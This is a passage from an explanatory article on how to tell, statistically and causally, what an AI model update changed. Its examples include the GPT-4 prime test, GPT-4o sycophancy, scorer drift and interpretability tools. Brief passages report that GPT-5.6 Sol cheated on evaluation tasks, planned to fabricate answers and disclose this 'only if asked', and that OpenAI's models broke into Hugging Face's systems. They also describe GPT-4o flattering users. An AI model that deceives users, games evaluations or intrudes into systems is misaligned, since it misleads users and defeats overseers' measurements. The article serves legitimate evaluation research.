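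A version's weight in the estimate can also differ from its share of the data. A standard regression that estimates one effect of the advice and adjusts for version gives more weight to versions in which the advised and unadvised groups were similar in size. Suppose half the data come from each version, but the team advised 50% of participants under the old version and 90% under the new. The regression estimate is then about 7.9 points, whereas a simple average would be 6.

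To let the effect differ between versions, the team adds an interaction to the regression:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 V + \beta_3 (A \times V) + \varepsilon$$

Here *A* is 1 for advised participants and *V* is 1 under the new version. The effect of the advice is *β*<sub>1</sub> (−10 points) under the old version and *β*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>3</sub> (−2 points) under the new one, so the interaction *β*<sub>3</sub> is 8 points. Even with 500 replies in each of the four combinations of advice and version, the 95% confidence interval for *β*<sub>3</sub> would run from about 1 to 15 points.

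*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends interaction terms and warns against separate tests, which here would mean testing the effect in each period and reporting that it was significant in one and not in the other. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Google Labs that shows why. The experiment tested an extra planning step in a tool that designs app screens from a written description. It ran for 54 days and 3.39 million tasks, and midway through it the platform replaced the models that generate the screens.

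| Server errors | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the control group | 1.303% | 0.328% |
| Relative change with the planning step | +4.1% | +15.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.8% to +10.1% | +5.4% to +25.9% |

The evidence that the planning step's effect changed after the upgrade is weak, even though only the later interval excludes zero. The gap between the two estimates is 11.5 points, with an approximate interval of −0.4 to 23.4 if they are independent. In absolute terms, the planning step added about 0.05 percentage points to the error rate in both periods (4.1% of 1.303 and 15.6% of 0.328). The relative increase was larger after the upgrade because other errors had become rarer. Before reporting an interaction, a team should check that it appears on the scale that matters to users.

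The error rate in the control group fell by three-quarters between the two periods. Zhang and colleagues decline to attribute this fall to the upgrade, because traffic and the season had also changed. They randomised between planning and no planning, so their experiment supports only that comparison.

Sometimes part of the old data applies directly to the new version. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE for models that help decide which patients receive some form of care. Researchers sort patients by whether the old and new models would make the same decision. The earlier trial already provides evidence about the new model for patients on whom the two agree, so new data matter most for the rest. This works because the model affects patients only through its decision. Two versions of a chatbot will rarely give the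 same reply word for word, so a team would need good reason to treat similar replies as equivalent.

### Gradual rollouts

So far, the team has known which version produced each reply. If the provider releases the update over several days, a label based on the announced date will be wrong for some sessions. Let *r* be the share of sessions labelled "new" that really used the old version, and *s* the share labelled "old" that used the new one. With true rates *p*<sub>old</sub> and *p*<sub>new</sub>, the rate among sessions labelled "new" is (1 − *r*)*p*<sub>new</sub> + *r* *p*<sub>old</sub>, and the rate among those labelled "old" is (1 − *s*)*p*<sub>old</sub> + *s* *p*<sub>new</sub>. Subtracting one from the other gives

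$$\text{observed difference} = (1 - r - s)(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})$$

With *r* = 0.20 and *s* = 0.05, a true difference of 12 points appears as 9 points. Wrong labels also make a treatment's effects look more alike across versions. If the advice has an effect of 10 points under the old version and 2 under the new, the team will estimate effects of 9.6 and 3.6.

Dividing the observed 9 points by 0.75 recovers the 12 but widens the confidence interval by a third. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the team knows *r* and *s*. If *r* could be anything from 0.10 to 0.30, the true difference could be anywhere from 10.6 to 13.8 points, even before allowing for sampling error. The correction also assumes that mislabelled sessions are otherwise typical. If the provider updates its heaviest users last, the sessions wrongly labelled "new" come mostly from them, and the formula no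 longer holds.

Leaving out the rollout period is simpler and often better. Zhang and colleagues excluded the rollout days and a short trial phase at the start from their before-and-after comparison. This removed about a fifth of the control group's tasks. Teams that do this should choose the excluded dates without looking at the outcomes.

### One series without a control group

Many studies have no control group, only a record of how often the assistant agreed each week. An interrupted time series analysis uses the trend before the update to predict what would have happened without it. The usual model is

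$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where *D<sub>t</sub>* switches from 0 to 1 at the time of the update, *t*<sub>0</sub>. The sudden jump is *β*<sub>2</sub>, and *β*<sub>3</sub> is the change in slope.

Suppose agreement falls by a point a week from 30% in week 1 to 25% in week 6, and then, after an update, from 22% in week 7 to 17% in week 12. The averages for the two halves are 27.5% and 19.5%, which suggests an 8-point effect. But extending the earlier trend gives 24% for week 7, so the drop at the update is only 2 points. The other 6 points would have happened anyway if the trend had continued, though six weekly figures are weak evidence that it would have. The method also counts the effects of anything else that began in week 7 as effects of the update.

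The analysis needs a realistic estimate of how much the series varies from day to day. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action on average. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20, most likely because the order of the items changed each day. A team that estimated noise only from same-day repeats could mistake this extra variation for an update. It is safer to treat each day as one observation and allow for similarity between neighbouring days.

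Vasilyev identified three changes in the services, which left little or no trace in the chat interface. Mistral's chatbot changed in the middle of the month and stayed changed. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days in the week before its successor came out. Claude Sonnet 5 differed from normal on six days between 18 and 24 September, with one normal day in between. A statistical model with a single permanent step would suit only the Mistral change.

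If a team doesn't know when an update happened and picks the week with the biggest jump, it is more likely to find a change that isn't there. A 12-week series can be split in 11 places. If nothing changed and the weeks are independent, the chance that at least one split passes a test at the 5% level is roughly one in four. The biggest jump also tends to overstate any real change. A permutation test therefore has to repeat the search in each shuffled series and compare the biggest jump there with the biggest jump in the original data. If neighbouring weeks are alike, the team should shuffle blocks of weeks instead of single weeks.

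The team should preferably date the update from something other than the outcome, such as reference prompts or the provider's notices. Vasilyev had such evidence for Sonnet 5. On the six days when its scores changed, the model also answered a separate question about its knowledge cutoff with August 2026 instead of January. If several dates remain possible, the team can report the estimate for each. It should never choose the date from the advised group's results, because a strong effect of the advice would then look like an update.

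### When the scorer changes too

A language model that scores the replies can also change. Suppose the control group's agreement is 30% in weeks 1 to 6 under the old scorer and 22% in weeks 7 to 12 under a new one. The team runs the new scorer on the stored replies from weeks 1 to 6 and gets 25%. The change of scorer accounts for 5 of the 8 points, and the change in the assistant for the other 3. If the old scorer is still available, the team should also run it on the later replies. A different split would mean that the gap between the two scorers is larger for one version's replies than for the other's.

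Shifts of this size are realistic. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade student essays, including 977 written in Portuguese as practice for Brazil's national school exam. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, the newer one was systematically harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000. A school that switched to a harsher model between two year groups could have mistaken the drop in marks for a real decline in writing. The usual check, correlation with human marks, would not have revealed the problem, because all 12 models had similar correlations (0.47 to 0.56) even though the harshest and most lenient were 219 points apart.

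Sunkavalli also tested remedies. Adjusting each model's scores using human marks on a fixed set of essays removed almost all of the false 133-point decline, and 30 to 100 essays gave most of the possible improvement. Re-scoring just 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts. But adjustment could not make two models' scores agree on individual essays, and averaging repeated scores from one model made those scores more stable without making them more accurate.

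One of the 12 models became unavailable partway through the study. When this happens, a team can still run the new scorer on old replies if it kept the full text. It should also have people score a sample of replies from each version, because a scorer that works well on blunt replies may incorrectly score those from a new version that disagrees politely. Re-scoring the old replies would not reveal this problem.

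Some teams now also let an AI agent choose and run the statistical tests. Changing the model behind such an agent can greatly increase its error rate. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an agent designed to report a non-existent effect at most 10% of the time. On one benchmark, it did so 8.2% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 78% of the time with Claude Haiku 3.5.

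Sun and colleagues propose testing each new version of the agent before it goes into use. Developers freeze the version and run it on newly simulated datasets in which there is no effect to find, covering a range of scenarios. They accept it only if an upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is at most 4.52% in every scenario. Since a bad version would eventually pass by luck if developers tried often enough, update number *r* gets a shrinking allowance for error:

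$$\delta_r = \frac{6(\delta - \delta_0)}{\pi^2 r^2}$$

These allowances never add up to more than *δ* − *δ*<sub>0</sub>, however many updates follow, because the infinite series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to *π*²/6. The remainder, *δ*<sub>0</sub>, covers possible errors about the standard reference analysis. With *δ* at 0.5%, the chance of ever accepting a version whose false-positive rate exceeds 4.52% in a tested scenario is at most 0.5%. Each later decision then has at most a 5% chance of a false positive (0.0452 + 0.9548 × 0.005 ≈ 0.05).

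In simulated drug studies and product experiments, versions accepted under this procedure had false-positive rates of at most 4.5%. When the developers deployed every update without a check, the rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%.

The guarantee assumes that real data follow one of the simulated scenarios and that the agent can't tell simulated studies from real ones. The agent must not learn from one study to the next while a version is in use, and each study gets one binding run. The model behind the agent must normally be a pinned snapshot. Sun and colleagues make an exception for an agent that can only choose among a fixed set of analyses, each carried out by ordinary code. Developers can then validate the rule "report an effect if any of these analyses finds one", so the guarantee still holds if the model is silently updated.

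The guarantee covers updates to the system under study only if the scenarios include them. An agent that compared the advised participants before and after week 7 would pass every test in which the assistant stays the same. But in a scenario where the advice is useless and an update lowers agreement from 30% to 22%, the same agent would report an effect more than 80% of the time with 500 replies in each half.

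### The update as the treatment

Some researchers want to know how the update itself affected people. An update released for reasons unrelated to the outcome can serve as a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control assign the treatment.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of this kind that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the companion app Replika and ChatGPT. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, after Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about minors. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users reported that it was colder than its predecessor. From the 30 days before each update to the 30 days after, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and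 from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, and users described a chatbot that was "gone" or had become someone else.

The sudden timing makes the Replika case fairly convincing, and a similar pattern two and a half years later at another company makes coincidence less likely. But the figures describe posts, and the people posting may have changed. If 13 of 100 posts are negative in one month and newcomers add 40 complaints the next, the share rises to 53 of 140, or 38%, without any regular poster changing their mind. Following the same people across the update would help, as would a comparison with a forum for another companion app that didn't change that month. OpenAI had also announced GPT-5 in advance, so some of the reaction may have started in the "before" period. De Freitas points out that Reddit users are a self-selecting group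 and that the wording of a post isn't a clinical assessment. The study is good evidence that the updates distressed some attached users, but the 25-point and 13-point rises aren't estimates of how many users were distressed.

*Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) also compared online comments before and after the GPT-5 release. Average sentiment fell only from 0.479 to 0.435, a difference that just passes the usual test of significance (p = 0.03). A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that a new model caused so small a change, because other news about the company could have had the same effect. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that after an update, some users instruct the chatbot to restore their companion's behaviour or move the companion to another platform. Those who remain on the new version weeks later are therefore a selected group.

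A natural experiment is much stronger when the change is later reversed and there is a control group. A US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The outcome was the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that were merged within seven days. Hua compared each developer with their own record and removed effects shared by all developers on the same day. Any other explanation of the result would need a cause that affected only the Fable 5 users, stopped when they lost access and resumed when they regained it.

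Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). As a placebo test, Hua compared the weeks before the release with the suspension, since the developers lacked Fable 5 in both. The difference was −2.6 points (−6.2 to 1.1), so there was no clear sign of a spurious effect, but the test could have missed one as large as the estimated effect of Fable 5.

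The developers did not always use Fable 5 when they had access to it. They named it in 82.3% of their pull requests before the suspension, 0.9% during it and 26.9% afterwards, so access raised use by about 54 percentage points on average. As with a gradual rollout, the effect of using the model should be larger than the effect of access. Dividing the access effect of 1.4 by 0.54 gives 2.6. Hua's own estimate is 2.7, with an interval from −2.6 to 8.0.

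The paper's title goes further than this evidence supports. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the people who opened them had merged 95% themselves, and more than 90% were already being merged before Fable 5 came out. A better model could have raised the merge rate only slightly, and it could have improved the code in ways that merging doesn't measure.

Control groups can also shrink during a study. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested whether new models helped developers at one company by comparing AI users with non-users in the same month. It also tested a made-up release in August 2025, when no model came out, to check whether users' gains were growing anyway. None of the three real releases had a clear effect. But after the last one, Claude Opus 4.6, only 36 developers still worked without recorded AI use, so the estimate for that release was very imprecise. The comparison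 would also have missed any effect that reached users and non-users alike, for example through shared code.

### What no analysis can rescue

If the team had advised all its participants on the day of the update, it would know only that agreement fell by 12 points. The advice could have caused the whole fall, or 4 points of it with the update causing the other 8, or the advice could have lowered agreement by 20 while the update raised it by 8. Even a million more replies would only make the estimate of the total change more precise. To separate the two effects, the team would need other information, such as replies to a fixed set of false statements that it had sent without the advice both before and after the update. These replies could stand in for a control group if the update affected them in the same way as replies in real conversations.

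Other losses are just as permanent. If the team never tried the advice under the old version and the provider has retired that version, the team cannot find out what effect the advice would have had on it. If the team kept the scores but deleted the replies, it cannot correct for a new scorer.

A team without a record of which version produced each reply may still be able to describe the period as a whole. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on 291 conversations that developers had with ChatGPT between May 2023 and January 2025 and then shared on GitHub. ChatGPT changed a great deal over those 20 months. Wang and colleagues treat the combined figures as a summary of a mixed period, without assuming they hold for any one model. Their June 2025 survey of developers gave a somewhat different picture of how long such conversations last. They think changes in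 ChatGPT over time may partly explain the difference, but they don't attribute it to any single cause.

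## Working out what changed without seeing inside

A team may know that an update changed a model's replies and still not know what the provider did. The best-known attempt to find out is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which appeared in July 2023, when many users already suspected that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become worse. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The snapshots were available under dated names, so it was clear which version had produced each reply, but people disagreed about what the replies meant.

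### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In one test, the researchers asked whether a number such as 17077 is prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Confino (2023), writing in *Fortune*, led with GPT-4's fall from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem", and many readers concluded that the model had lost an ability.

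But all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". The score of a system that gives the same answer to every question depends entirely on the mix of questions:

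| Numbers in the test | Always answers "prime" | Always answers "composite" |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 100% | 0% |
| Half primes, half composites | 50% | 50% |
| Every whole number from 1,000 to 20,000 | 11% | 89% |

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task and that only how they answered had changed. They argue that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long first stage of training, which is too expensive to repeat for an update. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and more frequent, affects which capabilities a prompt brings out. This argument is weaker today because developers now use later stages of training to teach models to reason through hard problems, so an update could add or remove capabilities.

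In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 random composites between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the later one. Always answering "prime" would have scored 50%, so the March version must have been doing something more. The difference between the two sets of composites explains most of the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. They had used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have a factor below 30, and more than half are even. The March version could often recognize these easier numbers as composite.

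Ability and habit can be separated with two rates. Let *h* be the share of primes that the model calls prime, *f* the share of composites that it calls prime, and *q* the share of primes in the test. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,h + (1-q)(1-f)$$

The difference *h* − *f* is zero for any system whose answers don't depend on the question, even if it gives one answer more often. In June, GPT-4 called 2.4% of the primes and 0.2% of the random composites prime, a difference of about 2 points. If the March version did as well on the primes as it did in the first draft, it called about 30% of the random composites prime, a difference of 68 points. On Narayanan and Kapoor's harder composites, the difference was close to zero in both months. So GPT-4 did become much worse at telling primes from random composites, at least with this prompt.

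Most of that loss arose because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Its average reply was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. Without the instruction, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. A different prompt might have made the model write out its working again, which would mean the ability was still there but harder to elicit.

For 19997, the March version listed the primes up to 139 and stated that none of them divides the number. Chen and colleagues count this as correct reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor call it a pretence because the reply doesn't show a single division. The text alone isn't enough to determine which reading is right.

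The code test shows how far formatting can distort a result. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems, asked for "the code only", and sent each reply straight to an automatic judge. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had put its code between triple quotation marks, which a chat window uses to display code but which the judge could not run. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version still passed 52%. With only 50 problems, that 18-point gain could be due to chance.

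In another test, formatting errors made the older version look less capable than it was. An agent that looks up answers in Wikipedia scored 1.2% with the March GPT-4 and 37.8% with the June one. The March version sometimes found the right answer but did not write it in the format the agent's software required, which caused an error.

The raw scores are useful to someone whose program runs the model's replies unedited, because that person did face a fall from 52% to 10%. To make a claim about programming ability, though, a team has to remove the formatting from the replies before scoring them, which is easy if it has stored them in full.

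The team that measures agreement with false statements can't tell whether an update made the assistant more agreeable or worse at telling true from false, because all its test items have the same right answer. It should add true statements. If the update raises agreement with false statements from 20% to 30% and agreement with true ones from 80% to 90%, the gap stays at 60 points, and the assistant has only become more agreeable. If agreement with true statements instead stays at 80%, the gap narrows to 50 points, and the assistant has become worse at telling true from false, or at least at showing that it can.

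### Which part to credit

Chen and colleagues could describe these changes in detail but could not trace them to a cause inside the product. Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Getting Worse?* (2023) quotes Zou: "These are black-box models." Part of the difficulty is Michaelov and colleagues' credit assignment problem, which is that several parts of a product could produce the same change. If an assistant gets better at arithmetic, for instance, the provider may have trained the model further or connected it to a calculator.

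Even a change in the rule for picking tokens could be responsible. Suppose the assistant's agreement with each false statement depends on one choice between two tokens, and it agrees 20% of the time at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to about 1.6 would increase agreement to 30%, with the same weights and instructions. Michaelov and colleagues note that providers of closed products generally don't say which rule they use.

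They call a further difficulty the information restriction problem. A closed chat product returns only text, but many questions about a model concern replies it nearly gave. In one of their examples, the model completes a sentence about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" is an unusual ending but physically possible, whereas "water" is not. A researcher who can see the probabilities can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", but one who sees only the text learns just the model's top answer, which may be neither.

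Asking a model questions is a poor substitute for reading its probabilities directly. A chatbot can write that it is 80% sure of a diagnosis, but that figure may not match the probability the model gives to its answer. Asking which of two sentences is grammatical also changes the task, because the model must answer a question about language, which tends to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that gives the probability of any token a researcher chooses. They also know of no closed model that provides its internal states, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output.

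### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

For example, when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, outsiders at first had little information about what had changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman calls ChatGPT 'annoying' as users protest its overly agreeable* (2025) reported on 26 April that there was no detailed changelog. OpenAI had said that the update changed how the model saved memories, made it better at science and mathematics, and steered conversations towards "productive results". Nothing in this description suggested that the model would flatter users more, but they noticed it within days.

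Outsiders could also see a plausible cause. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched the GPT-4o update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Someone had extracted the system messages from before and after the fix, and *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows the differences. The old message told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid flattery.

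This explanation was wrong, although a suspicious instruction, a fix that seemed to work and an employee's statement all supported it. Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled out the phrase as the cause, and that other observers said the phrase had been in the instructions for much longer. The new instructions were a temporary measure while the company replaced the model. A patch can reduce a behaviour without undoing its cause, so a patch that works doesn't show what the cause was.

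OpenAI's first full statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to both training and system prompts, so readers still could not tell which had been at fault. On 2 May, OpenAI explained in far more detail that it had combined several changes to training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write replies that score well on such signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies.

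No outside test of ChatGPT could have revealed this. Only OpenAI knew about the reward signal or had the results from before the launch. In those results, most of the standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

The timing would also have made outside tests hard to interpret. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI changed the instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old model on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. A team that compared replies from Saturday and Monday might have measured the effect of the new instructions, the restored model or both, depending on the account it used.

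OpenAI's explanation is also limited. The company calls it an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part", although each had looked beneficial when tested separately. It also found that users' stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so in general. With full access to the system, OpenAI could narrow the cause to a particular round of training, but could not immediately tell how much each change contributed.

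### Comparing the app with the API

Outsiders can often narrow down a cause by sending the same prompts to the app and to the API, which lacks the app's instructions, memory and tools. When ChatGPT became more flattering in April 2025, a team could have used the API name "chatgpt-4o-latest" to send prompts to its newest model without the app's instructions. If those replies had also become more flattering, the hidden instructions could not have been the whole cause. In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse while the API stayed the same. This suggested that the cause was in the app, but did not show which of the app's three faulty changes was responsible.

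The inference depends on the app and the API using the same model, which outsiders usually can't verify. A provider may update one several days before the other, or add hidden text to API requests as well as app requests. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that providers offer models without the surrounding product, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3, or let researchers control more of that product.

### Changing one part at a time

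When both snapshots are available through the API and the team has both sets of instructions, it can test every combination. In the running example, the results might be as follows:

| Agreement with false statements | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot | 20% | 22% |
| New snapshot | 24% | 30% |

The new instructions add 2 points with the old snapshot and 6 with the new one. The new snapshot adds 4 points with the old instructions and 8 with the new ones. There is therefore no single way to divide the 10-point rise between the two changes. The team can report that each change had a larger effect when combined with the other, and give both figures for each. Something similar may have happened in April 2025, when changes that had passed their tests individually caused problems in combination.

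This kind of experiment quickly becomes large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference between those two effects of the instructions at the 5% significance level, the team would need about 3,550 replies in each of the four cells. If six parts of a product may have changed, there are 64 combinations of old and new parts. Most teams will have to start with the one or two parts most likely to have changed.

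Researchers can easily vary some parts of a system even in the ordinary app, which often lets users switch off memory, web search or personal instructions, and sometimes choose the model. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of asking for step-by-step reasoning by changing one line of their prompt. They learned more from this than they would have from any amount of extra data on the original prompt.

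An unchanged system also needs repeated testing, because its replies vary between runs. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 27% of its answers differed between the March and June versions. They also ran each version twice, and 2.8% of answers differed between the two March runs and 7.0% between the two June runs. Readers need these repeats to judge how much of the 27% was due to the update.

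Published instructions would make such experiments easier, and Willison wanted OpenAI to publish its system prompts so that nobody had to extract them by trickery. A dated history is more useful than the current text. If everyone had been able to see that "match the user's vibe" was in the instructions long before the flattery began, few would have blamed that line, except perhaps in combination with something new. But a history shows only which instructions changed, so the team still has to run the old and new ones to find out whether the difference matters. For most products, it can do this only with an approximation of the rest of the system.

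### Open models as stand-ins

With an open-weight model, a research group can build the whole system and change any part of it. To investigate OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o's flattery, the group could train two copies of such a model identically, except that one also gets a reward for thumbs-up ratings. If that copy flatters users more, such ratings can cause flattery. That would make the explanation more plausible, but it wouldn't show that the ratings caused GPT-4o's flattery, because GPT-4o had different training and a different mixture of rewards. Finding no difference would be even weaker evidence, since the effect might appear only in larger models or together with the other changes.

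Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce models that behave differently, so the group should train several copies of each kind. It also needs more than the weights to find out where a behaviour came from. Michaelov and colleagues recommend Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, families of open models whose makers also publish the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training.

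Many university groups can't afford to run large models themselves. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, eDIF, give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. A researcher can record those states as the model writes a reply, alter them, and see whether the reply changes. These facilities remove much of the cost of studying open models, but they can't give researchers access to the internal states of ChatGPT or Claude.

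### What companies and the law let outsiders see

A few organisations have agreements with developers that give them closer access to closed models, but this doesn't always produce a clear answer. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The model cheated so often that discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks. The estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, and METR does not treat it as a robust measurement. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond others, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied. Such agreements can give outsiders information they would not otherwise get, but they may be unable to check it.

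The law gives university researchers little help with this problem. Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers approved by a national regulator can request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. The article covers a chatbot only if it counts as part of such a service, and it gives access to data the company holds, such as records of what users saw. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act grants broader powers, but to the European Commission, which can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand access to it, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Neither article gives an ordinary research team the right to inspect a model's weights or rerun an old version of a product. For a study like the one in the example, access still depends mainly on what the provider sells or agrees to share.

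Developers have begun to disclose more voluntarily. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for publishing cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour, together with six reports from the previous six months. According to Pearl's *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (2026), OpenAI intends to publish such reports even when it has not fully explained or fixed the behaviour. This should speed up disclosure, but a report may describe a behaviour without identifying its cause.

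One report shows what users miss. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries of unfinished work so that it could continue later, and these sometimes included instructions to deceive the user. In one case, the user wanted historical information that was unavailable, and the summary included an instruction to make it up and be transparent "only if asked". An outsider would have seen an invented answer and might have attributed it to ignorance. OpenAI could see from the summary that the invention was deliberate in at least one sense, because the model had already written an instruction to invent.

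As Pearl describes them, four of the six reports concern unreleased models, and none identifies the source of a change that users had noticed in ChatGPT. The company also decides what to report, and SiliconANGLE describes two incidents affecting outsiders that OpenAI handled differently. When its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI followed its usual procedure for security incidents and disclosed the breach the next day. But it regarded its models' activity on a wiki as another example of misalignment that it had already documented. The number of published reports therefore depends on how a company classifies events as well as how often they occur, so it cannot be used to compare versions or developers. Anthropic's *Alignment* lists a similar report by the company, published on 9 October, on unintended actions by Claude.

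Safety documents for ordinary updates are another source. In its document for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, OpenAI explains that it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most use happens there, and capability tests at the highest. This disclosure is a large improvement on April 2025, and outsiders who want comparable figures now know which setting to use. But they can't determine from test results alone what in the training produced them.

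Companies can also search real conversations for problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI uses AI models to find past conversations in which the user's mood got worse and check whether ChatGPT's behavior could have caused it. The search covers only users whose settings allow this use of their data. Researchers who rely on donated conversations can use the same method, but they will rarely have enough data to detect an effect limited to a small group of users.

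### What access to internal states would settle

Even if providers gave researchers everything they asked for, fairly mundane items would probably help most in working out which part of a system caused a change. A checksum would show whether the weights had changed. Logs would show which instructions, tools and model produced each reply, and the ability to rerun an old configuration would let researchers swap one part at a time. None of this requires understanding what goes on inside the network.

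Internal states matter when the question is how the model produced a reply. Suppose the new version agrees that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. A researcher could train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to recognise from the model's internal states whether it is processing a true or a false statement. If the probe classifies the claim as false but the model still agrees with it, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation. But information can be present in a network without affecting the reply. To test whether it affects the reply, the researcher has to alter the relevant internal state and see whether the answer changes.

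The tools make errors, and those errors may differ between versions. Suppose that in 20% of the replies where a model agrees with a statement, it has information that the statement is false, and that this rate is the same before and after an update. A probe that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the model has that information, would flag 26% of those replies (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). If the probe is right only 80% of the time on the new weights, it would flag 32%, and the team would measure a 6-point rise even though the true rate stayed at 20%. The team therefore needs to retest the probe after an update, just as it may need to retest the scorer on new replies.

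Anthropic researchers developed the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The tool averages measurements over many positions in a text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy positions were corrupting the average. Their improved lens, which works mostly by discarding groups of measurements that give poor readings, revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Two researchers who examined the same model with different versions of the lens might therefore have reported different concepts. The code and a demonstration on an open model are public, so others can check how much the choice of lens matters for that model.

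The researchers with the best access to AI models no longer expect to explain them completely soon. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

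Both teams still see value in studying internal states. Lindsey expects them to become more important because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so there is less to learn from their text. Anthropic investigates unwanted behaviour with tools that translate internal activity into words, and runs monitors based on these tools in its products. But Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A research team should probably treat their output as evidence for or against an explanation that the team can also test by experiment.

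Even a perfect account of how GPT-4o produced its flattering replies in April 2025 would not have shown which change to its training was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the reward based on users' ratings, then without the changes to memory, and so on, with repeated runs to allow for chance. An outside team could not have done this even with full access to the finished model's internal states, because it would also have needed the training data, the reward signals and a great deal of computing power.

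## Why an output is not direct evidence of a value

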